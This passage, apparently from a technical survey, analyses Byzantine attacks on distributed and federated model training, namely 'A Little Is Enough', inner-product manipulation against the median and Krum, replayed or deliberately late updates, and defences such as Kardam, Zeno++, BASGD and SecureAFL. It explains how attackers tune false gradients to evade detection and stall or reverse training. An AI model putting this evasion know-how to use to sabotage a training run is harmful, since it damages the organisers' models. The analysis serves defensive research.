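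The claim in "A Little Is Enough" to have beaten all existing defences was too broad. One NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the submitted paper hadn't considered DRACO, a 2018 method that has contributors compute gradients redundantly and makes no assumption about the size of false updates.

### What an organiser could see

The false value falls within the normal spread of honest values for any one parameter at any one step. At z = 1, about 16 per cent of honest values lie above it, and at z = 1.5 about 7 per cent do. A test that looks for outliers parameter by parameter would have to throw out many honest values to catch the false one.

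The false update is easier to recognise as a whole vector than one parameter at a time. The most obvious sign is that all the attackers send identical copies. They can add a little random noise to each copy, but this makes Krum slightly less likely to select them. The false update also lies above the mean in every parameter, whereas an honest one does so in only about half. Attackers can disguise this by deciding at the start which half of the parameters to push up and which half to push down. The allowed range is the same in both directions, so they can still shift each parameter just as far.

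When z is well below 1, the false update is also suspiciously close to the average. In a model with a million parameters, honest updates all lie at a similar distance from their average, because so many independent errors add up in each. An update at a third of that distance would stand out to anyone who checked, although Krum favors such closeness. As another NeurIPS reviewer remarked, "undetected" therefore means that particular aggregation rules failed to reject the attack.

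The attack is much harder to hide over many steps. Its shift stays in the same direction, so defences that add up each contributor's updates can detect it, just as they can detect a reversed gradient. Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 against rules that ignore past updates, and the models trained under every one of those rules lost significant accuracy.

The model's poor accuracy might still warn the organiser. Baruch and colleagues considered sabotage the less interesting use of their method because the server notices it and the attacker gains nothing afterwards. A NeurIPS reviewer disagreed that the attacker gains nothing, since a company could profit from wrecking a competitor's training run. It is also doubtful that the server would notice. In the experiments, the CIFAR-10 network was known to be capable of 59.6 per cent accuracy, but an organiser training a new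 kind of model has no such number to compare with.

### Does the noise have the right shape?

Baruch and colleagues assume that the updates are independent and come from the same distribution, and conclude that they are normally distributed. This doesn't follow, because although an average over a large sample tends towards a normal distribution, a gradient computed from a few examples can have almost any distribution. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the noise nearly normal for standard image recognition when contributors compute each gradient from a large batch of examples. They expect several separate clusters of values when batches are small, and heavy tails (rare but very large values) in language tasks or with imbalanced data.

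If the noise is skewed, attackers can push the median further from the mean in one direction than in the other. In Karimireddy and colleagues' skewed example (mean 1.5, median about 1.26), 12 attackers among 51 can't raise the median even as far as the mean. But they can lower it to about 1.16, roughly 0.39 standard deviations below the mean, although most of that gap exists without any attack.

More importantly, honest updates must vary enough for the attack to hide among them. The published *A Little Is Enough* states this condition in its abstract, which requires the variance between contributors' gradients to be "high enough". One reviewer thought this condition was the paper's real subject and wanted a proper analysis of it.

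Larger batches make the condition harder to meet. Using four times as many examples per gradient halves σ_j. This also halves the attack's shift, which is a multiple of σ_j, but leaves the true gradient unchanged. Under plain averaging, the level δzσ at which the run stalls halves too. Baruch and colleagues varied z and the number of attackers but not the batch size, so this prediction is based on the square-root rule rather than a test of ALIE.

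Larger batches help much less when contributors hold different data, because part of the spread between their updates then comes from differences in the data, which larger batches don't remove. Baruch and colleagues chose the harder case for an attacker, in which all contributors draw on the same data.

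## How does inner-product manipulation turn a bounded error into movement the wrong way?

"A little is enough" pushes each parameter in a direction unrelated to the loss. In inner-product manipulation (IPM), the attackers instead send vectors that oppose the true gradient, and they choose the vectors' size to suit the aggregation rule so that the aggregate points the wrong way too. Xie and colleagues introduced the attack in *Fall of Empires*, so some later papers call it FOE.

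### When the permitted error is larger than the gradient

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It is positive when the vectors are less than 90 degrees apart and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. If the server moves the model by −γA, where A is the aggregate, the loss changes by about −γ⟨g, A⟩, where g is the true gradient. Xie and colleagues therefore require that

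⟨g, E[A]⟩ ≥ 0

where E[A] is the expected value of the aggregate over the contributors' random samples. If this inner product is negative, small steps raise the loss on average.

Earlier proofs for the median and Krum limited the distance between the aggregate and the true gradient. Suppose this distance can be at most 2. If the gradient has length 10, the aggregate points at most 12 degrees away from it. But if the gradient has length 1, an aggregate of the same length can point in the opposite direction and still be within the limit. Xie and colleagues accept the earlier proofs as correct but argue that a bounded distance isn't enough to protect training.

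The attack should get easier as a run approaches a minimum, because gradients shrink. The gradient can be small enough for the attack to work during most of a run, since the permitted error grows with the gradient noise. If the noise is ten times as long as the gradient, the aggregation rule's output can point the wrong way long before training is nearly finished.

The bound on the error also limits the damage. As the model moves uphill, its gradient usually grows, and once the gradient is longer than the permitted error, the aggregate must point the right way again. So a rule with a bounded error should lead to an error floor rather than divergence, provided the noise doesn't grow with the gradient.

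The condition is weak, because a rule that always returned zero would meet it and never train anything. It is also too strict. Suppose a server receives −0.3, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and knows that two of the five contributors are attackers. If the three highest values are honest, their average is 0.13. If the three lowest are honest, it is −0.13. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so a rule that looks at one step alone must either return zero or have the wrong sign in one of them.

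### The median

Xie and colleagues give an example with one parameter. Three honest contributors send gradients of −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of the five values is −0.1, so the parameter goes up when it should go down. This median is one of the honest values, and sending −0.2 instead of −4 would have had the same effect. If the honest values were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, with the same spread around a larger average, the same attack would give a median of 0.8, which only shortens the step by a fifth.

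Their theorem covers the worst case, in which the attackers are just short of half, so that n − 2f = 1. Let σ be, for this theorem only, the smallest noise in any single parameter. The theorem states that the attackers can make the inner product negative if every entry g_j of the true gradient satisfies

|g_j| < σ/√(n − f − 1)

The proof treats each parameter separately:

1. Suppose g_j is positive. All f attackers send values below the lowest honest one.
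2. There are f + 1 honest values, so the middle of all 2f + 1 values is the lowest honest value.
3. According to a bound that the proof takes from the statistics literature, this lowest value is on average at least σ/√(n − f − 1) below g_j. If g_j is smaller than that, the expected median is negative.
4. For a negative g_j the attackers send values above the highest honest one, and the expected median is positive. Every term of the inner product is then negative.

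The third step doesn't hold for every kind of noise. Suppose 12 of 25 contributors are attackers, and each honest value has a 99% chance of being 0.01 and a 1% chance of being 1.01. The honest values then have a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, which makes the theorem's limit 0.029. The mean is below that limit, so the condition is met. But the attackers can't make the median negative, because the 13 honest values are all positive and form a majority.

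If the noise is normal, the bound fails for two honest contributors. It holds for three or more, but greatly understates what attackers can do. The lowest of 13 honest values is on average 1.67 standard deviations below the mean, so 12 attackers can reverse gradient entries almost six times as large as the theorem's limit of 0.29 standard deviations.

Attackers can do this even when they make up well under half of the contributors. With 10 attackers among 100 contributors and normally distributed noise, the median moves by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is enough to reverse the update to any parameter whose noise is ten times its gradient.

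### Krum and the small false vector

Krum would discard a large false vector as too far from the rest, so the attackers all send −ε times the average of the honest gradients, with a small ε. The distance between these copies is zero, which gives each a good score.

Xie and colleagues illustrate this with six honest values, 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three false values of −0.1. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its four nearest neighbours, then returns the value with the lowest score. Each false value is at distance zero from the other two, and its next nearest neighbours, 0 and 0.02, add 0.01 and 0.0144, for a score of 0.0244. The lowest-scoring honest value, 0, scores 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1 although the honest average is 0.22. The attackers could lower their value to about −0.22 before Krum would return an honest value instead.

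The theorem for Krum again takes the largest number of attackers that the rule allows, n − 2f = 3. Each copy then has f − 1 identical neighbours, and only two distances to honest gradients count in its score, while an honest gradient's score has f + 1 nonzero terms. If v̄ is the average of the honest gradients, the false vector wins under these conditions:

- every honest gradient lies within a distance ‖v̄‖ of v̄
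- any two honest gradients are at least ε‖v̄‖ apart
- the number of honest contributors, n − f, exceeds 2(ε + 2)²/ε² + 2

The last condition is severe when ε is small, as these values calculated from it show.

| ε | Honest contributors needed | Attackers | Contributors in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 18 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 50 | 103 |
| 0.1 | 885 | 882 | 1,767 |

The first condition is restrictive too, because it rules out gradients that are mostly noise. Xie and colleagues call it reasonable when the variance isn't too large, but that excludes the late stage of training, when their general argument is strongest. They point out that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and in practice Krum is much easier to defeat than the conditions suggest.

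Suppose the noise is independent and spread over very many parameters. The squared distance between a small reversed vector and an honest gradient is then about σ² + (1 + ε)²‖g‖², compared with 2σ² between two honest gradients, where σ is again the noise in the whole gradient. With 11 attackers among 25 and ε = 0.1, Krum selects the false vector once the noise is more than a third as long as the gradient. A lone attacker among 25 needs noise about 1.1 times as long as the gradient, because it has no copies to help it. It doesn't need to see the others' gradients, since it can reverse its own and shrink it to a tenth, which gives a vector almost as close to them.

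With ε = 0.1 and plain gradient steps, the model moves uphill at only a tenth of its normal speed. Some optimisers remove this limit on speed. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* describes a family of methods in which the server takes only the direction from the aggregated vector and sets the step length separately. Under such a method, a tiny reversed vector causes a full-sized step uphill. Muon, an optimiser developed for training language models, belongs to this family.

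### The experiment with 25 contributors

Xie and colleagues tested both tactics on CIFAR-10, using a small convolutional network and 25 contributors who each computed gradients from 50 pictures. They attacked only after training had made progress, starting at epoch 100 in their main demonstration. At each step of the attack, they replaced randomly chosen honest gradients (12 when attacking the median, 11 when attacking Krum) with −ε times the average of the remaining honest ones. They averaged ten repetitions of each run and compared accuracy and training loss with those of unattacked runs.

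The median failed at ε = 10 and at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0, when the attackers sent only zeros, training stopped making progress. Counting the honest and false values explains these results better than the extra variance the paper suggests. With 12 zeros among 25 values, the median is zero unless all 13 honest values have the same sign, which happens for about one parameter in 4,000 if the values are mostly noise. At ε = 0.1, the median is usually the false value, which is just on the wrong side of zero. At ε = 10, the false values often lie beyond all the honest ones, so the median is the most extreme honest value on that side. If noise dominates, that value is about six times as large as a typical entry of the honest average, so the model takes long steps in the wrong direction.

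Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and withstood ε = 10. With 14 honest contributors, the theorem's conditions allow only values of ε between about 1.38 and 1.47, so none of the three successful attacks meets them.

Both rules had passed earlier tests because the attacks in those tests did not expose their weakness. Blanchard and colleagues sent reversed gradients scaled up to be very large, which Krum easily rejects. Yin and colleagues changed the labels of the attackers' training data, and Xie and colleagues think it very likely that the resulting false values fell on both sides of the honest ones and partly cancelled out.

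### Fewer attackers, and later tests

Attackers made up 48 and 44 per cent of the contributors in those runs. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* used 5 attackers among 20 contributors, a smaller but still large share. These are its accuracies on CIFAR-10 when contributors had similar data and sent one gradient per round.

| Aggregation rule | No attack (%) | ε = 0.5 (%) | ε = 100 (%) |
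|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 82.4 | 81.2 | 10.0 |
| Median | 78.8 | 44.4 | 33.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.1 | 51.3 | 35.0 |
| Krum | 67.5 | 58.2 | 50.6 |
| Centred clipping | 82.2 | 81.2 | 8.8 |

Against the small version of the attack, the median and the trimmed mean did far worse than no defence. Krum's results at ε = 100 are odd, because Krum should reject such long vectors and lose no accuracy. It did so on MNIST, scoring 96.2 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent at ε = 0.5. Krum also scored only 60.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 when the attackers added random noise, so its scores may vary a lot between runs. Centred clipping matched the plain average at ε = 0.5 and collapsed with it at ε = 100. Its clipping threshold was probably too high to have much effect.

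Differences between contributors' data make the problem worse by adding to the spread that attackers exploit. On MNIST with very uneven data, the small attack reduced the median's accuracy from 80.1 to 15.6 per cent and the trimmed mean's from 96.7 to 21.5 per cent. The plain average still reached 95.4 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues found in their 2025 benchmark that IPM is effective against Krum and rules that work parameter by parameter, but has a limited effect overall. When contributors had similar data and sent one gradient per round, it lowered average accuracy across the defences from 96.9 to 67.3 per cent on MNIST, but only from 74.7 to 69.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. Their formula multiplies ε by the sum of the honest gradients, while Xie and colleagues use the average, so with 16 honest contributors the same ε makes the attack 16 times as strong.

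The attack is still a common test. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) used it, alongside ALIE, to test a method that relies on the trimmed mean. In *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), which treats FOE and IPM as separate attacks, the median collapsed under FOE only when a subset of the contributors took part in each round. Attacker majorities don't seem to fully explain this, because they should endanger the other robust rules in the test too, and those didn't collapse. Random selection does sometimes produce such majorities. If 5 of 20 contributors are hostile and each round draws 5, attackers have a majority in about one round in 14.

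### What a plain average loses

Under a plain average, IPM only rescales the step, multiplying it by the same factor as reversed gradients do, 1 − δ(1 + ε). With 7 attackers among 16 contributors, 52 per cent of the step remains at ε = 0.1 and 30 per cent at ε = 0.6. If the seven sent zeros instead, 56 per cent would remain. The step reverses only when ε exceeds 9/7, or about 1.29.

At a fixed learning rate and without noise, the two attacks make the run about 1.9 and 3.3 times as long. Raising the learning rate recovers more than it would after ordinary sign flipping, because the false vectors are exact multiples of the honest average and so shrink the noise along with the signal. Once the organisers scale the step back up, the run matches what the nine honest contributors would have produced alone. If noise limits the speed of training, that run needs about 16/9, or 1.8, times as many steps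 as one with 16 honest contributors. The attacks create no error floor, because the false vectors shrink as the gradient does.

### How visible the attack is

The easiest things to check are an update's length, its direction compared with the others, and whether other updates are identical to it. The cosine is a common measure of direction. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The table gives calculated values for 14 honest contributors with independent noise. "Early" means the noise is half as long as the gradient, and "late" means it is ten times as long.

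| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the false update at ε = 0.1, relative to an honest one | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Length of the false update at ε = 10, relative to an honest one | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Cosine between the false update and an honest one | −0.90 | −0.28 |
| Cosine between two honest updates | 0.80 | 0.01 |

Early in training, both versions are easy to spot. Late in training, the large version is less unusual in length, and at ε = 3.5 it would be exactly as long as an honest update. The small version becomes more conspicuous, but only to a defence that checks for short updates, and clipping sets no minimum length. SignGuard, one of the defences Zhang and colleagues tested, rejects updates that are much shorter or much longer than the median.

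Even a cosine of −0.28 gives the attack away, because in a model with a million parameters two unrelated vectors would typically have a cosine of about 0.001 if the noise were spread evenly. Real noise is uneven, so chance values are larger. The false update stands out because it contains part of every honest contributor's noise, reversed. If 11 attackers instead reverse the average of gradients they have computed themselves, the cosine shrinks to about −0.03. Seeing the honest gradients makes the attack more precise but also easier to trace.

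Attackers can easily avoid sending identical updates. Against the median, the false values only have to lie beyond the honest ones, so they can all differ, like the −4 and −2 in the example. Against Krum, the attackers can add separate noise to each copy. In the late case with 11 attackers among 25 and ε = 1, they could add noise nine tenths as long as the honest noise. Their updates would then be 94 per cent as long as honest ones, and Krum would still choose one of them. The step would be very noisy, but on average it would move the model uphill.

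Adding up each contributor's updates across steps would expose these attackers too, unless they shrink their updates, as in the test that SafeguardSGD failed. These totals would have revealed little in the experiment by Xie and colleagues, because the attackers changed at every step and each contributor was hostile about half the time.

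## What can an attacker achieve with old or late updates?

A correct gradient can do harm if it arrives at the wrong time, so an attacker doesn't have to make up a false one. In a synchronous run, everyone works on the same version of the model and the server waits for all the answers. An attacker can replay a gradient from many steps ago, or compute the right gradient but send it so late that it holds everyone up. In an asynchronous run, the server applies each update as it arrives, so an attacker can send stale updates, computed on an old version of the model. Honest contributors' updates will often be stale too.

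### Replaying old gradients

Take a model with one parameter x and a loss of x²/2, so that the gradient is simply x. A share δ of the contributors always sends gradients from D steps ago. (During the first D steps, they repeat the very first gradient.) Under plain averaging, and without noise, the model moves as follows:

x_{t+1} = x_t − γ((1 − δ)x_t + δx_{t−D})

If D is long compared with the time an honest run needs to settle, the old gradient hardly changes while the model adjusts to it. It acts like a constant vector, and the model comes to rest where the two terms cancel:

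x_t = −(δ/(1 − δ)) · x_{t−D}

After another D steps, the attackers are replaying gradients from this resting point, which push the model to a new resting point on the other side of the minimum. If δ is below one half, the error changes sign every D steps and shrinks only to δ/(1 − δ) of its previous size. With δ = 0.4 and D = 1,000, two thirds of the error remains after every 1,000 steps.

At the learning rate of the earlier sign-flipping example, an honest run halves its error in 69 steps. Halving the error under replay takes 1,600 to 1,700 steps, about 24 times as long. With a tenth of the contributors replaying, it takes about 5 times as long. The attack creates no error floor, because the old gradients eventually shrink too. But attackers who replay the first gradient for the whole run send a constant vector, which does create an error floor.

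Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried the same values on CIFAR-10, with 4 of 10 contributors sending gradients 1,000 steps old. SafeguardSGD caught none of the attackers, so it averaged all ten gradients. Accuracy still reached 91.4 to 91.6 per cent, compared with 91.7 per cent using honest gradients alone. The researchers consider the attack weak because an old gradient is still partly correct.

The one-parameter example suggests some more specific reasons, one of which is the length of the run. A delay of 1,000 steps lasted only two of the run's 140 epochs. Even if the error had shrunk by just a third every 1,000 steps, less than a trillionth of it would have been left at the end.

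The example also assumes that the model settles well within 1,000 steps. A neural network typically settles quickly in a few steep directions and keeps drifting slowly in many flat ones, where a gradient from 1,000 steps ago still points roughly the right way. When D is short compared with the settling time, x_{t−D} is almost equal to x_t and the attack has almost no effect. The falling learning rate also weakens the attack. At a hundredth of the starting rate, 1,000 steps move the model about as far as 10 steps did at the start, if the gradients are the same size. Allen-Zhu and colleagues tried only one delay, so a longer one might do more damage, especially early in training, when the model changes fastest.

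### Stale updates in asynchronous runs

An asynchronous server applies each update as soon as it arrives and sends the newest model back to that contributor, so fast machines never wait for slow ones. But almost every update is stale. If 50 machines work at the same speed, the other 49 each deliver an update while one is computing, so a typical update is 49 steps old when it arrives.

Deliberately stale updates have about the same average effect here as replay has in a synchronous run, except that δ is the attackers' share of the updates rather than of the contributors. An attacker can raise that share by answering faster, since resending an old gradient takes no computation. If one of ten contributors is an attacker and answers six times as fast as each of the others, it supplies 40 per cent of all updates. At ten times their speed, it supplies more than half, and the swings in the one-parameter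 example then grow instead of shrinking.

The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all compare updates computed on the same version of the model, but an asynchronous server has only one update at a time. It could collect the last few, but Xie and colleagues point out that the same attacker may have sent all of them. Honest updates in such a collection also differ more than usual because they were computed on different versions of the model, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

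### Judging contributors by their own past

*Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) proposed Kardam, the first defence for asynchronous runs. The server measures how much a contributor's gradient has changed since its last update, divides this by how much the model has changed, and rejects the update if the ratio is unusually high. It also limits how often a contributor may send updates, and gives older updates less weight. With a weight of 1/(1 + τ), for example, an update that is τ = 9 steps old counts a tenth as much as a fresh one.

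These checks are poorly suited to detecting a replay attack. An attacker that sends the same old gradient every time has a ratio of zero, the smoothest possible record. If the server measures an update's age from when it last sent that contributor a model, the attacker can also make its old gradient count as fresh by fetching the newest model and ignoring it.

Damaskinos and colleagues claim that Kardam slows training by less than f/n, where f is the number of attackers it is set up to tolerate and n is the number of contributors. But when Xie and colleagues tested it against attackers who multiplied their gradients by −10, Kardam rejected nearly 99 per cent of the honest gradients along with all the false ones, so a run would need about a hundred times as many updates. The test was harsh, because 4 or 8 of the 10 contributors were attackers and Kardam is designed for at most a third. The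 attackers could also send long unbroken series of updates, which Kardam assumes they can't. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) still concludes that Kardam can't resist malicious attacks, because it assumes attackers who are too weak.

### A reference gradient, or a set of buffers

Xie and colleagues' own method, Zeno++, gives the server something to compare with. The server computes a gradient v on data that it trusts, rescales each incoming update g to the same length, and accepts it if

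γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where ρ and ε set how strict the test is. Roughly, an update passes if it points less than 90 degrees away from v. In the experiments, the server refreshed v every ten steps, so this tests fairly directly whether an update still suits the current model.

Zeno++ doesn't require the sender's identity or an honest majority, and it still made reasonable progress when 8 of 10 contributors were attackers. But because gradients are noisy, it also rejected about half of the honest updates. Without an attack, it was still only a little slower than an undefended run, possibly because the updates it keeps are more useful than the ones it rejects. If they were equally useful, the run would need twice as many updates.

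*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) introduces BASGD, a method that needs no trusted data. BASGD assigns each contributor to one of B buffers, and each buffer averages the updates it receives. Once every buffer holds at least one update, the server combines the averages with a median or a similar rule, applies the result and empties the buffers. If an attacker floods the server with updates, they all go into the attacker's assigned buffer.

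The drawback is that the server must again wait for contributors. If nobody assigned to a buffer responds, the run stops until a timer expires. The server then discards the stored updates and redistributes the contributors who did respond among the buffers. Using more buffers protects against more attackers but makes these stops more likely. Slow honest machines also reduce the protection, because Yang and Li's proof limits the combined number of attackers and heavily delayed contributors. With 11 buffers and a median, that limit is 5, so if three honest machines are too slow, the proof covers only two attackers.

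### SecureAFL

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SecureAFL*, fill in the missing updates with estimates. When a contributor sends an update, the server does the following:

1. It calculates the same kind of ratio as Kardam and rejects the update if the ratio is above the 80th percentile of all those recorded so far.
2. For each of the other n − 1 contributors, it estimates the update that the current model would produce. It starts from that contributor's last update and corrects for how far the model has moved since, using the way gradients changed over the last few steps.
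3. It takes the coordinate-wise median of these estimates, together with the new update if that passed the first test.

The median includes only one value per contributor, however many updates each sends, so an attacker gains nothing by flooding. The estimates are rough. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, their error averaged 81 per cent of the true update's length early in training and 59 per cent towards the end. Guessing zero would always give 100 per cent. The defence still depends on the estimates. Against attackers who adapted to the defence, the full method misclassified 18 per cent of the test pictures, compared with 90 per cent when either the estimates or the filter was removed.

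Gao and colleagues compared several defences on CIFAR-10 with 50 contributors, 10 of them attackers. The contributors' data differed, and updates were up to 10 steps old. The table shows the percentage of test pictures misclassified, and random guessing would misclassify 90%.

| Defence | What it must trust | No attack | Sign flipping | Random vectors | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
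| None | Every contributor | 22 | 48 | 80 | 86 |
| Kardam | Fixed identities, and at least two thirds honest | 25 | 33 | 45 | 87 |
| BASGD | A limit on attackers and slow machines combined | 29 | 42 | 81 | 89 |
| Zeno++ | Clean data on the server that resemble the contributors' | 23 | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| SecureAFL | Fixed identities, an honest majority and limited delays | 23 | 29 | 30 | 35 |

Kardam did much better against sign flipping here than in Xie and colleagues' test, probably in part because the attackers were within its limit. Zeno++ slightly outperformed SecureAFL under the adaptive attack, even though the server had only 100 clean examples. But Zeno++ became much more vulnerable when Gao and colleagues made the contributors' data more uneven, because the server's examples then matched that data less well.

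None of the ten attacks that Gao and colleagues tested relied on sending stale updates. The server gave every contributor, honest or not, a randomly chosen recent version of the model, so delay affected all of them alike. When they raised the maximum age from 5 to 50 steps on Fashion-MNIST, SecureAFL's error stayed low. When attackers sent random vectors, Kardam's error rose sharply once the maximum passed 20 steps, and eventually came close to that of guessing. These results support the idea that honest delay makes other attacks harder to detect, but they don't measure what an attacker could do by choosing its own delay. An attacker that keeps sending one old gradient would pass SecureAFL's filter just as it passes Kardam's, and only the median would limit the damage.

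SecureAFL also needs a lot of memory for large models. For a model with a billion parameters, keeping three past differences for each of 50 contributors would mean storing 150 billion numbers, or about 600 gigabytes at four bytes each. The largest network in Gao and colleagues' timing tests had a million parameters.

### Making everyone wait

In a synchronous run, each step takes as long as its slowest contributor. Suppose a step normally takes 60 seconds and the server gives up on a contributor after 180. An attacker computes its gradient correctly but sends it after 179 seconds. Every step then takes about three times as long, so the slowdown factor is about 3 when measured in hours, but 1 when measured in steps. A single attacker can slow a run with a thousand contributors as easily as one with ten, and no aggregation rule helps, because the update is valid.

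A tighter deadline limits the damage. If the server moves on after 75 seconds with whatever it has received, an attacker can lengthen a step by at most a quarter. But an honest machine that needs 90 seconds contributes nothing, and if its data are unlike anyone else's, the model never learns from them. Organisers can help slow machines meet the deadline by giving them smaller samples.

Another option is to recruit backup contributors. The server might enlist 110 machines and continue as soon as 100 have answered, so that it takes at least eleven late attackers to delay it. This wastes one eleventh of the computing at every step, and without an attack the wasted work comes from the slowest honest machines. It also favors attackers who answer quickly with false updates. If 20 of 100 contributors are attackers and the server takes the first 60 answers, attackers who answer promptly supply a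 third of the accepted updates instead of a fifth.

Organisers can also drop contributors who are often late, but attackers can take turns. With 20 attackers, each needs to be late only once in 20 steps to delay every step, and plenty of honest machines on home connections are late that often. If 100 honest contributors are each independently late 5 per cent of the time, at least one is late in 99.4 per cent of steps, so waiting for everyone is impractical in a large open run even without an attack. Deliberate lateness is a greater threat to a small group whose server waits for everyone. In a fully asynchronous run, a late contributor delays only its own work.

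Timeouts can slow training even when they work as intended. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) studies pipeline training of language models on volunteers' machines. In an earlier system, SWARM, a machine that gets no answer in time sends its work to another machine. But if a machine fails during the backward pass, SWARM has to repeat the whole calculation for that piece of data, which Blagoev and colleagues say doubles the training time. Their own system replaces only the missing machines and cuts training time by up to 45 per cent. They designed it for crashes, but an attacker could fake a crash by deliberately disconnecting when it would cause the most delay.

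### What gives an old or late update away

A replayed gradient has normal length and noise because it was once an honest gradient. In Allen-Zhu and colleagues' test, the original Zeno selected each replayed gradient 63 per cent of the time and each fresh one 58 per cent. SafeguardSGD also failed to detect the attackers. It adds up gradients over one epoch and over six, and if the gradient changes direction slowly, a total that is two epochs old looks much like a current one.

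A server that keeps past updates can check whether a new one is an exact copy. An attacker can get past this check by saving an old version of the model and computing new gradients on it, although that takes as much work as computing an honest update. The server can then compare the update with a current gradient from trusted data, but noise may hide the mismatch unless the old gradient points in a clearly wrong direction. The server can also treat an update as suspicious if it arrives sooner than the machine could have computed it, but an attacker can wait before sending.

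Recomputing updates is more reliable. If the server assigns each contributor's sample, it can repeat the calculation on the correct version of the model, and noise can't explain any difference. If it checks a random 1 per cent of updates this way, it would catch an attacker who always replays old updates after about 100 of the attacker's updates on average. In an asynchronous run, the server would have to keep old versions of the model to do this.

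Recomputing a late update can confirm that it is correct, but not whether the contributor delayed it deliberately. The only evidence of that is the arrival time, and a slow machine could easily take 179 seconds to answer. Organisers could test for deliberate delay by shortening the timeout to 120 seconds without changing the work. If the same contributor now answers after 119 seconds, it could have answered sooner under the longer timeout.

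## How much damage do the median and trimmed mean let through?

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean depend little on how extreme a false value is, so attackers can't move them arbitrarily far. Attackers can still bias both rules by a certain amount at every step. This bias is easy to calculate for a single parameter.

### The bias for one parameter

Suppose 12 of 51 contributors are attackers, and the 39 honest gradients for one parameter are normally distributed around the true gradient with standard deviation σ. All 12 attackers report values far below the honest ones.

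The median is the 26th of the 51 values in order of size. The attackers' values occupy the first 12 places, so the median is the 14th-lowest honest value instead of the 20th, which is the median of the honest values alone. On average, the 14th-lowest of 39 normally distributed values lies about 0.39σ below their mean.

The symmetric trimmed mean drops the 12 lowest values, which are all the false ones, and the 12 highest, which are honest. It then averages the 27 lowest honest values, so its result is too low. The lowest 27/39 of a normal distribution has a mean φ(0.50)/0.69 ≈ 0.51 standard deviations below the centre, where φ(0.50) is the height of the bell curve at the cut-off. (With exactly 39 values, the shift is slightly smaller, about 0.50.)

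The bias shrinks quickly with fewer attackers. With 10 attackers among 100 contributors, it is about 0.14σ for the median and 0.21σ for the trimmed mean. With one attacker among 100, it is about 0.01σ for the median and 0.03σ for the trimmed mean. With 4 attackers among 10, both rules return the average of the two lowest honest values, which is about 0.95σ too low.

### Where progress stops

If the true gradient is g and the attackers report very low values, the median averages g − 0.39σ. While g is large, the attack only shortens the step. At g = 0.39σ the median averages zero, and for smaller positive g it points the wrong way. The error floor for this parameter is 0.39σ, or 0.51σ with the trimmed mean. Attackers can create this floor without knowing the gradient. With the median, the parameter settles where its gradient is 0.39σ if they always report low values, or −0.39σ if they always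 report high ones.

The table gives slowdown factors calculated from these biases for the average path of a run, assuming a quadratic loss, small steps and a gradient that starts at 2σ.

| Target gradient | Slowdown with the median | Slowdown with the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6σ | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 0.45σ | 2.2 | never reached |
| 0.3σ | never reached | never reached |

A gradient of 1σ is large for a neural network, where the noise in one component of the gradient can be several times the component itself. The median can make progress on a parameter only while the noise is less than about 2.6 times the gradient. For the trimmed mean, the limit is about twice the gradient.

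Larger batches lower the floor because the noise σ falls with the square root of the batch size. If the noise is ten times the gradient, the median needs batches about 15 times as large to point the right way on average, and the trimmed mean needs batches about 26 times as large. Early in training, when gradients are larger, most of that extra computation would be wasted, so organisers might do better to increase the batch size as the run goes on.

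Both rules are also noisier than a plain average when nobody attacks, assuming normally distributed noise. With many contributors, the median's variance is about 1.57 times that of the average. A trimmed mean that drops 12 of 51 values at each end has about 1.18 times the variance. When noise limits the speed of training, the defence alone slows training by roughly these factors.

### Extreme values do the most harm

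Lowering one contributor's value can never raise the median or the symmetric trimmed mean. So in any single step, attackers who want to push the result down can do no better than report the lowest values they can. ALIE keeps false values within the normal spread, which helps hide them but doesn't push the result further than the lowest values would.

This doesn't hold for the kind of trimmed mean used in the original ALIE experiments, which keeps the values nearest the median. That rule discards a very distant value without also removing an honest one from the other side, but a moderate value stays in the average. The table shows the calculated bias, in multiples of σ, when all 12 attackers report the same value and each trimmed mean keeps 27 of the 51 values.

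| Distance of the false values below the honest mean | Median | Symmetric trimmed mean | Mean of the 27 values nearest the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 1σ | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 2σ | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Very far | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Attackers do more than twice as much damage against the nearest-values rule when they hide. Bulyan has the same weakness because its last stage also averages the values closest to a median.

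An attacker can bias the median just as much while staying close to the mean, so a sensible attacker would stay there to avoid detection. But hiding weakens an attack on the symmetric trimmed mean, where attackers who stay within one standard deviation of the mean lose about a quarter of the bias they could cause.

### What the proofs guarantee

Yin and colleagues proved limits on this damage for a slightly different kind of run. Each of the n contributors holds a fixed set of k examples and computes its gradient on all of them in every round. For a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, the distance from the best parameters after T rounds is at most

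(1 − λ/(L + λ))^T · D₀ + 2Δ/λ

where D₀ is the starting distance, λ and L are the least and greatest curvature of the loss, and Δ is the error in the combined gradient. Leaving out the number of parameters and logarithms, Δ is of the following order:

- for the median, δ/√k + 1/√(nk) + 1/k
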